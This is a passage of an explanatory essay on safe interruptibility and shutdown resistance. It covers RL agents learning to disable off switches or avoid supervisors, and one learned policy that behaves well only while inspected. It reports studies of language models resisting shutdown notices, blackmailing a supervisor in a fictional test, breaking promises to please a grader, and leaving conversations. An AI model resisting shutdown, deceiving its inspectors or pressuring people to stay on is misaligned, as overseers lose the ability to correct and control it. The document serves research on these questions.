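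Parents can easily apply the first part of this finding by saying what the time-out is for. *Time-Out with Young Children* reports that children were less disruptive during time-out when their parents gave the reason beforehand. But a child who can already say why she is in time-out, and who hits her brother again ten minutes later, may be like the players whom the explanation did not help.

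## When a reinforcement learning agent learns to avoid interruption

Most players of the pirate game disliked the attacks but never learned that their own clicks caused them. An artificial agent also has to work out which of its actions led to a loss, but its programmers choose how it does this. The learning algorithm's rule for updating value estimates determines which estimates fall after an interruption.

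Researchers disagree about whether such agents will learn to avoid interruption. Some argue that any agent that maximizes reward has a reason to avoid it, because the agent earns less reward when stopped. Orseau and Armstrong trace this concern to Omohundro and Bostrom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still raises it, saying that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown to preserve its goals. Others argue that whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on the learning rule. A loss of reward changes behavior only if the algorithm counts the loss against the actions that led to it, and some common algorithms do not.

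### Interruption as a forced action

The warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because it treated being shut down in the rain as a property of the outdoors, just as it would have treated half the boxes being missing. Orseau and Armstrong propose that the overseer instead take control of the robot's actions for a while. The robot then records that it went out, turned around and came back in. Turning around brings no reward, but it is a separate action with its own value estimate, so going out can keep its value.

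Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, *I*, determines when to interrupt, for example when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff or an operator presses a button.
- The interruption policy, π-INT, determines what the agent does in the meantime, such as stepping back or standing still.
- The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent obeys when *I* calls for an interruption.

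If *I* is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise, the probability that the agent takes action *a* is

θ*I* × π-INT(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × π(*a*),

where π is the agent's own policy. With θ = 0.9, the agent obeys the button nine times out of ten and otherwise carries on. An overseer would presumably prefer θ = 1. But an agent that always steps back from the cliff never finds out what its other actions there would do, and this can prevent it from learning the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start lower and rise toward 1.

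Under the formal definition, an agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some way of raising θ to 1 under which the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. The agent does not have to collect as much reward as an uninterrupted one, which would usually be impossible.

### An example with two states

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show that maximizing reward and being safely interruptible can conflict. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 starts in state 1, where it can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2, one action earns 1 and another earns 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2 and force the agent to take the action that earns 0.

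Without interruptions, the best policy earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 forever earns 0.9 at every step, for a return of 1.8. If the overseer interrupts half the time in state 2, moving there is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) + 0.5² / (1 − 0.5) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75.

The true figure is lower, because the last term assumes that no more interruptions follow. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives should therefore stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. A safely interruptible agent should instead keep moving to state 2.

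Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, give different results here. Both keep a table of value estimates, with one entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in each state *s*. After every step they move the entry for the latest action part of the way toward a target:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × target.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in the target. Q-learning adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there, discounted in the same way.

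In state 2, the action that earns 1 is worth 2 if no interruptions follow. The forced action is worth at most 1, since it earns nothing now and at best a return of 2 from the next step on, which discounting halves. The targets for moving from state 1 to state 2 are then as follows:

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Target | reward + γ × value of best next action | reward + γ × value of next action taken |
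| No interruption in state 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Interruption in state 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Average if half of visits bring an interruption | 2 | at most 1.75 |

The Q-learning agent learns that the forced action is a poor one, but it keeps returning to state 2. Its estimate for moving there does not fall, because the target is calculated as if the agent will choose the better action next time. The Sarsa agent's estimate for moving falls below 1.8, so it learns to stay in state 1.

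By the functional definition, the same interruption punishes a Sarsa agent but not a Q-learning agent, even though both lose the same reward and neither has a separate penalty for being interrupted. A learning agent that loses reward therefore does not always learn to avoid the loss, although the lost-reward view of time-out seems to imply that any subject would.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When an interruption forces the next action, the modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses that action's value in the target rather than the value of the forced action.

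### Why on-policy learning is not the cause

Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses this distinction to explain why the two algorithms respond differently to interruption.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the distinction does not predict how an algorithm will respond. They generalized the interruption scheme to any situation where the executed action may differ from the one the policy selects, such as when a robot's movements are constrained, its motors are damaged, or a supervisor inspects the policy before letting it act. They call the agent's own policy the "virtual policy" and the policy that results from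 the modifications the "empirical policy".

Sarsa can then take the next action in its update from either the policy that was executed or the agent's own policy. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the executed action and learns to avoid interruptions. "Virtual Sarsa" draws an action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and learns to ignore them. Both are on-policy, so the difference in what they learn depends on whether the update target assumes that the agent's future choices will be carried out.

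Langlois and Everitt also studied evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and favor those that earn the most total reward. This method uses no next-action target and treats the whole process as a black box, so anything that reduces the total reward, including an interruption, counts against the policy.

This largely reconciles the two positions. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives has a reason to avoid interruptions that reduce that reward. But when an overseer overrides the learner's actions, Q-learning produces an agent that would maximize reward if the overrides stopped. The dispute is therefore mostly about which kind of agent a given training method produces, and reinforcement learning methods can differ in this.

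### Changing the situation or changing appearances

Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that can lead an agent to avoid interruptions if it responds to them. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to bring about situations in which the overseer interferes less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. A child does something similar when she hits her brother only while her father is out of the room. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to change the policy so that it does not trigger interference, for instance by looking harmless to an overseer who inspects it.

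They tested for both incentives with a task that an agent could perform in reality or in a simulation. The agent could complete the task as intended, which earned 2 points in reality and 0 in simulation, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earned 3 and 1. Whenever the agent entered reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, and the agent lost 3 points. To make sure the agent explored both settings, the environment sent it to the one it hadn't chosen 10 percent of the time.

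Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from the rules:

| Algorithm | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
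| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did far worse because the supervisor stopped them nearly every time and they never adjusted. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay where there was no supervisor, which shows the state incentive, but it did not learn to behave well in the simulation. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well when the supervisor was checking and exploited the flaw afterwards.

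Langlois and Everitt say that the agents with the lowest scores are arguably the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. An overseer who judged the agents by their reward would choose the one that deceives the supervisor.

Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In another test, an agent on its way to a goal could drink whisky for a small reward, but random actions then replaced most of its own. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which left the off switch alone in the other environment, drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which disabled the switch, avoided it. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions cannot distinguish an overseer's intervention from damage it does to itself, unless the designer records the two differently.

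### Gridworlds and a red button

In 2017, two groups showed agents learning to avoid interruption in simple simulations. Leike and colleagues placed an agent in a small grid representing a warehouse. It earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step, and each episode lasted at most 100 steps. To reach the goal, the agent had to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the episode ended. A short detour led to a button that disabled the interruption.

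Two other agents used neural networks instead of tables. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, avoided this only after a small change to the code made it learn from the action executed instead of the one it had proposed.

On the interruption square, Rainbow would propose "left", toward the goal, and the interruption would replace that action with "up", into a wall. If Rainbow records "left", it learns that moving left from this square often fails, as if something were blocking the corridor. If it records "up", it learns only that moving up gets it nowhere. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that override unsafe actions, points out that replacing actions generally changes both the transitions and the rewards from which an agent learns. A programmer who stores the proposed action instead of the one taken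 could therefore undo the protection that Q-learning offers.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, trained a Q-learning agent that learned to disable its off switch. The agent earned 10 points for each step on a blue square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere, over trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated person walked around the grid and occasionally pressed a red button, after which remote control moved the agent away from the blue square.

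An agent that was never interrupted earned 9,967 points. An agent interrupted only after training earned 5,655 and never disabled the button, since it had never learned that doing so would help. But an agent interrupted during training learned to go to the button, disable it and return, and earned 9,945. The agent earns 11 fewer points for a step off the blue square than for a step on it, so by spending two steps off the square to disable the button, it gave up 22 points and avoided losing about 4,300.

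This does not contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof, which covers interruptions that force the agent to take one of its own actions. For this agent, remote control was probably an event in its environment, and Q-learning learns about such events as it does about any others. The pigeons' time-outs were also of this kind, because the experimenters turned off the lights and stopped the food but did not control the birds' movements. A Q-learning agent in a pigeon's place could well have learned to postpone the time-outs.

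To prevent this, Riedl and Harrison switched the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation during the interruption, so that it seemed to remain on the blue square and earn reward. The agent then never learned to disable the button, although it spent 263 steps physically away from the blue square or returning to it. However, in one version, the agent got its real sensors back as soon as the interruption ended and had to walk back to the blue square. With the button in a different place and no penalty for being off the blue square, this agent learned to disable the button every time.

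### When several agents learn together

An agent may also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical case of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob behind. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate, which stops Adam from braking even though his brake still works.

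El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Q-learning does not solve this problem if each car learns only about its own actions. In their proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose that both usually choose 0, and an overseer sometimes forces the second agent to choose 1. The first agent then earns a point less often when it chooses 0, so it lowers its estimate of that choice's value. It observes only the change in its reward, because the second agent, along with any interruption of it, is part of the first agent's environment.

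They offer two solutions. If every agent can observe the others' actions, it can keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions, so one agent's forced choice does not distort the others' estimates. Otherwise, the system can signal each interruption to all the agents, and each agent can leave that step out of its learning.

### What the proofs assume

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent shutdown breaks the second condition because the agent can't get from it to any other state. The proof therefore suits a robot that an operator repeatedly stops and restarts better than one that the operator turns off for good.

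The need to explore also limits how quickly the agent can become obedient. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. With natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore about 7 percent of interruptions after a million steps and 5 percent after a billion, which few operators would accept in an emergency stop. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that these slow schedules guard against the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

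Orseau and Armstrong also modified an idealized agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that sufficient intelligence alone makes an agent resist interruption.

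These proofs don't establish how well an agent will perform when it regains control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated drones, using Langlois and Everitt's framework. The drones had a memory of recent observations, which kept updating while a supervisor steered. After they got control back, they were more likely to collide with other aircraft, because the interruption had left them with a misleading memory, not because they had learned to avoid the supervisor. In the best design, giving the memory information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74 percent.

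### Scoring an episode that stops early

Training usually consists of separate attempts, or episodes, and an interruption may end one early. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways for the programmer to set the learning target for the last step. The programmer can treat the stop as final and use only the step's reward, *r*, or treat the task as unfinished and use *r* + γ*v*, where γ is the discount factor and *v* is the estimated value of continuing from the state in which the agent stopped.

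Consider an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns 1 at every step. If it continues forever, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If each step costs it 1 instead, its return is −10. The two methods give these targets for the last step before a stop:

| Reward per step | Stop treated as final | Remaining value estimated |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10 |

When the agent earns reward at each step, treating the stop as final makes a step that leads to it look 9 points worse than one that does not, so the agent has a reason to avoid being stopped. When the agent loses a point at each step, the same method makes stopping look 9 points better, so the agent has a reason to seek it, much as animals and children sought time-outs from unrewarding work. Estimating the value of the steps that would have followed removes both reasons, because the last step is then worth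 the same whether or not the episode stops.

Leike and colleagues also note that a shutdown with a return of 0 can give an agent either reason.

Q-learning has the same problem, because an episode that has ended for good has no best next action to put into the target. Pardo and colleagues showed this with a Q-learning agent in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. The agent lost a point for each move, and episodes lasted at most three steps. When the agent treated the time limit as final, it learned to head for the nearer goal. It learned to head for the more rewarding goal when it instead estimated the value remaining at the time limit, even if it could not reach that goal in three steps.

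They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop in episodes of only 200 steps. With estimated values, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. In tests where the time limit was part of the task and the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, although it would then have fallen over.

Pardo and colleagues recommend estimating the remaining value whenever something other than the task ends an episode, which would include an overseer. But the estimate has to be reliable. If an overseer always stops a robot at the same doorway, the robot has no experience of the room beyond it, so its estimate for that room may be badly wrong.

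### Deleting interrupted episodes

A programmer might try to avoid the scoring problem by deleting every episode that contains an interruption, so that the agent cannot learn from interruptions directly. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting these episodes is likely to bias what the agent learns and can even lead it to seek out situations where interruptions occur.

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. The safe route always gives a reward of ½. The risky route gives ⅔ half the time and nothing the other half, so its average reward is ⅓ and the agent should take the safe route. Now suppose an overseer interrupts the agent whenever the risky route is about to give nothing, and the programmer deletes those episodes. In the remaining episodes, the risky route always gives ⅔, so the agent learns to prefer it. The overseer then has to interrupt half of the agent's trips instead of none.

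The agent prefers the risky route because it learned from a selective record in which that route never fails, not because it learned to like interruptions. Overseers are likely to create records like this, since they tend to intervene when things are going badly. If they instead interrupted the successful trips, deleting those trips would make the risky route look worthless, and the agent would avoid it.

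El Mhamdi and colleagues' method of leaving out interrupted steps avoids this bias because, in their model, the chance of an interruption may depend on the situation and the action, but not on the action's outcome. Leaving out a step therefore removes good and bad outcomes in their usual proportions. They point out that the method would fail if, for example, the system removed every step that led to one particular state, because the agent would learn that it could not reach that state.

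### Policy gradients and language models

Developers train language models with a different family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. The proof for Q-learning does not apply to these methods because they do not need a table of values or a target based on the best next action. A language model also has too many possible states to try every action in each, since every text it might continue is a separate state.

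Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues classed these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible. A2C, the agent that learned to press the button, uses a policy gradient method.

Langlois and Everitt's results suggest that policy gradients do not simply maximize reward either. They tested an early policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to execute the actions the policy was least likely to choose. Evolution strategies learned to favor the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning always chose the best action despite the interference and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of the three. Langlois and Everitt left a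 precise account of its behavior to later work.

Language-model training does include a common kind of interruption, in which the system cuts off any answer that reaches a length limit. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training models to solve mathematics problems and giving cut-off answers a score of 0. At first, the limit cut off about 40 percent of one model's answers. During the first 100 training steps, this share fell sharply and the overall success rate rose, but the accuracy of finished answers initially fell. The model first learned to finish in time, and only later to solve more problems.

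The overall success rate is the share of answers the model finishes multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If a model finishes 60 percent of its answers and gets half of them right, it succeeds 30 percent of the time. If it finishes 90 percent and gets 45 percent of them right, it succeeds 40.5 percent of the time, even though its finished answers are less accurate. The model learned to avoid an interruption, but in a harmless way that the developers welcomed. It could not raise the limit, so it could only avoid reaching it by writing less.

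The developers also tried leaving unfinished answers out of training, and the share of unfinished answers then rose steadily. The finished answers became more accurate, but overall accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers intended.

The training method, GRPO, suggests a reason. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, describe it as a policy-gradient method that needs no separate model to estimate values. It generates several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model gives two right answers, one wrong answer and one unfinished answer, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, while the wrong and unfinished answers each score −1. If the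 developers leave out the unfinished answer, the right answers score about +0.7 each and the wrong one about −1.4. The unfinished answer then has no effect on training, whereas it would have scored −1 if it had been finished and wrong. On problems the model usually gets wrong, training therefore discourages finishing but not running past the limit.

GRPO has no value estimates, so it also cannot use Pardo and colleagues' solution of estimating what an unfinished answer would have been worth. Developers have mostly either penalized unfinished answers or excluded some or all of them from training. Li and colleagues excluded only unfinished answers that were not repeating themselves, but still found that the more they excluded, the faster answers grew and the closer their length came to the limit.

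The effects on accuracy are less consistent. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training language models, reports that leaving out unfinished answers made training more stable and improved results. It suggests that penalizing sound reasoning for being too long could confuse the model. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving out unfinished answers helped when the length limit was short, but penalizing them worked better when it was about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With a generous limit, an unfinished answer is presumably more likely to have gone wrong, so penalizing it is less often a mistake.

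## Whether language models' resistance to shutdown is learned avoidance

Models in the Skywork project learned from length limits during training to finish their answers within the limit. In tests of shutdown resistance, some language models go further and act to prevent or delay being turned off. A model can do this the first time it faces a shutdown, because it can read the shutdown notice. The behavior looks similar to that of Thomas's pigeons, which pecked to postpone a time-out, but the pigeons had already been through many time-outs.

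Resistance to shutdown would count as the time-out effect only if it grew with a history of being interrupted. Suppose an overseer has often stopped one copy of a model partway through its work and has never stopped another copy. If both resist shutdown equally often, the interruptions did not teach the resistance. If the first copy resists more, a further test is whether its resistance fades once it no longer prevents interruptions, as Pietras and Hackenberg tested with pigeons. History had this effect on Riedl and Harrison's gridworld agent, which disabled its off switch only if its overseer had interrupted it during training.

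### One notice, thirteen models

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

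Schlatter and colleagues then instructed the models in the prompt to comply with shutdown requests. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, its rate fell only to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when they wrote that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

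This experiment did not vary how often the models had been interrupted before, so it cannot show whether interruption taught them to resist. The instructions took GPT-5 from resisting nearly every time to never resisting, without any further training, which suggests that the resistance was not a fixed habit. Still, an instruction can outweigh a learned tendency without removing it, and such a tendency might return when the instruction is absent.

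### Finishing the task

The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to finish the user's task. Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising because nothing indicated to the models that shutdown would do anything except interrupt that task. This explanation resembles the lost-reward view of time-out. It holds that models resist shutdown because it prevents them from finishing the task, not because being off is itself aversive.

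Another explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority. Thorstad reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this at Google DeepMind in 2025 by strengthening the request to allow shutdown and telling three models exactly how to shut themselves down. The resistance disappeared, even when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if they were protecting themselves. Models have also complied when they were notified of the shutdown only after handing in their answers.

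The two explanations overlap, because the instructions conflict only while there is a task to finish. But if ambiguity were the whole explanation, a clear request from a confirmed operator should always stop the model. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, cut each one off partway, added a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

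They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on benchmark tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on those from Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real software developers. So a clear request nearly always worked, but some models carried on even after confirming the signature. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

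A few of these cases were probably mistakes. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

The six versions of the request offer better evidence that models were trying to finish their tasks. Five told the agent to stop. The other said only that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, and it produced the least non-compliance in all three settings. An agent trying to complete a task has little reason to continue once the work no longer counts. However, this message also did not mention termination, so an agent trying to avoid termination would have had less reason to resist.

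On SWE-bench, models complied least often when told that they had used 95 percent of their token budget and must stop. Kimi responded to one such request with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Leitenberg's pigeons, which pecked faster when a signal announced a time-out, may have been hurrying for a similar reason.

### Nearly finished work and doubtful requests

If a model's goal is to finish its task, it should resist interruption more near the end. Suppose finishing is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Stopping with 100 steps left loses 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, compared with about 0.90 with 10 steps left.

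The results fit this only partly. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 percent near the end, and models more often said they were nearly finished. But on Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5 percent around the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end. Much of this pattern came from one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, which was more likely to call the request suspicious early in the recordings. Its non-compliance fell from 21.6 percent to 2.9 percent over the course of the recordings.

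Suspicion can be reasonable, because an agent often reads files and web pages that contain instructions from strangers. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a shutdown request in the data that the agent was working on. In those last tests, the agent should have ignored the request. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without signature check | Stopped by a hidden request |
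|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied with shutdown requests it could check, but often carried on when it could not check them. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that Fable 5 resists being turned off, although it seems mainly to have doubted who was asking. This problem does not arise in time-out experiments with pigeons, because a pigeon cannot question whether the darkness is genuine.

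A separate model sorted the reasons the agents gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious in 39 percent of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22 percent. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in more than half of non-compliant responses. A stated reason may not be what caused the behavior, and Biyani and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of the agent's motive.

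### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and does not expect critics to dispute that some future models will too, unless developers intervene. The disagreement is over the stronger claim that such models will resist shutdown when continuing to operate would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad gives four reasons why Schlatter and colleagues' experiment offers little support for that claim.

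One limitation is that the models were solving math problems, so nothing they did could cause serious harm. Biyani and colleagues' tasks have the same limitation. An experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad also describes, partly addresses it. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. So a model may be willing to harm someone to stay on, at least in a fictional setting, although blackmail is far from a catastrophe.

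Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Biyani and colleagues used three sets of tasks, and their results show that the warning was justified. Qwen's non-compliance rate was 0.9 percent on SWE-bench and 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, so testing on either set alone would have been misleading.

Resistance to shutdown is not peculiar to Grok, although the third objection attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. The objection is correct about the results after the first added instruction, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, a later version, Grok 4.6, was among the most compliant models, and the highest rates of resistance came from models by three other developers.

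Finally, Thorstad points to Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that clearer instructions removed the resistance. This is the strongest of the four objections, because an overseer can easily give clear instructions. But the overseer has to think of them in advance, and an instruction that works in one situation may not cover the next. If a model resists because stopping would keep it from reaching its goal, the same reasoning applies to many other goals and kinds of interference. But if a sentence in the prompt reliably changes the model's priorities, that reasoning may do little harm in practice.

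This evidence doesn't show whether the resistance is learned avoidance. A model might ignore a shutdown notice because it generally tries to finish tasks, because earlier interruptions reduced its reward, or because it imitates characters in its training text who do not want to die. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about training.

### What training strengthens

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires. Models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people are likely to prefer. But a model that says it would rather stay on may not act on that preference, and raters may simply have liked answers in which the model sounded committed to its work.

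Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to care about its grader, the program that scores its work during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, some documents described what the grader rewards, and others said that OpenAI's leadership or another authority wants the opposite. For the other copy, the two preferences were swapped. The model is "reward-seeking" to the extent that the copies' behavior differs in line with the grader's preferences.

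In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

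Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The late version again sided with the grader more than the early one. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the gap changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at learning whatever was in the documents. However, the rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others, and it may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the result in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

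Højmark and colleagues' results suggest how a model could come to resist shutdown without ever having been interrupted, though they did not test shutdown. A reward-seeking model has a reason to ignore a shutdown notice if it believes its grader rewards finished work, and a reason to stop if it believes the grader rewards compliance. Adding a sentence to the prompt could change that belief, and with it whether the model resists.

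### How a trait spreads

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. In its simplest experiment, a small simulated policy chose among fixed actions and was rewarded according to the action's quality. A trait spread if the better actions tended to have it and declined if the worse ones did.

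For a trait that each response either has or lacks, the pressure depends on the covariance between the trait and the reward. This is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where *p* is the share of responses with the trait, *r*₁ is their average reward and *r*₀ is the average reward of the others. Suppose the trait is carrying on after a shutdown notice, and that finished tasks earn 1 and abandoned ones 0. If the model carries on half the time, the covariance is 0.25. If it does so 1 percent of the time, the covariance is about 0.01, so the pressure is much weaker. If it never carries on, the covariance is zero and training has nothing to strengthen.

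This suggests two ways for shutdown resistance to grow. The first would be learned avoidance. If developers interrupt a model in training and give the unfinished tasks a low score, resistance can earn reward directly, as postponing time-outs did for the pigeons. The second would not be learned avoidance, and it can happen even if nobody interrupts the model during training. If a model earns more reward by persisting at hard tasks, and if persistent models are also slower to accept an order to stop, resistance can spread along with persistence.

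In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They have checked it on several models and training methods. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that training diversity is one such pressure. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Højmark and colleagues also expect further training to favor reward-seeking, because it scores well across many tasks.

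A rule such as "finish before anyone stops you" might also work across many tasks. This depends on how often interruptions occur in training and how developers score them. With policy-gradient methods, the scoring can favor either finishing early or running longer. Researchers could use Van der Weij and colleagues' framework to measure this pressure in a model's training, but they would first have to record the interruptions.

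### Models that leave conversations

Some models will end an interaction if they can, which can look like escape. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models recorded conversations between people and chatbots, and let them leave by calling a tool, writing a particular phrase, or saying, when asked, that they wanted to leave. Models left between 0.28 and 32 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues estimate that the real rates are lower, between 0.06 and 7 percent, because models left more readily when the earlier replies came from a different model, and because some apparent decisions to leave were false positives.

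Models left conversations when users abused them or asked for something harmful, but also when a user insisted on taking the assistant's role. One model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake and it lost confidence in its ability to help.

Leaving a conversation is partly separate from refusing a request. In up to 13 percent of the real conversations, a model chose to leave but would not have refused. When Ensign and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the models refused less often but tended to leave more often.

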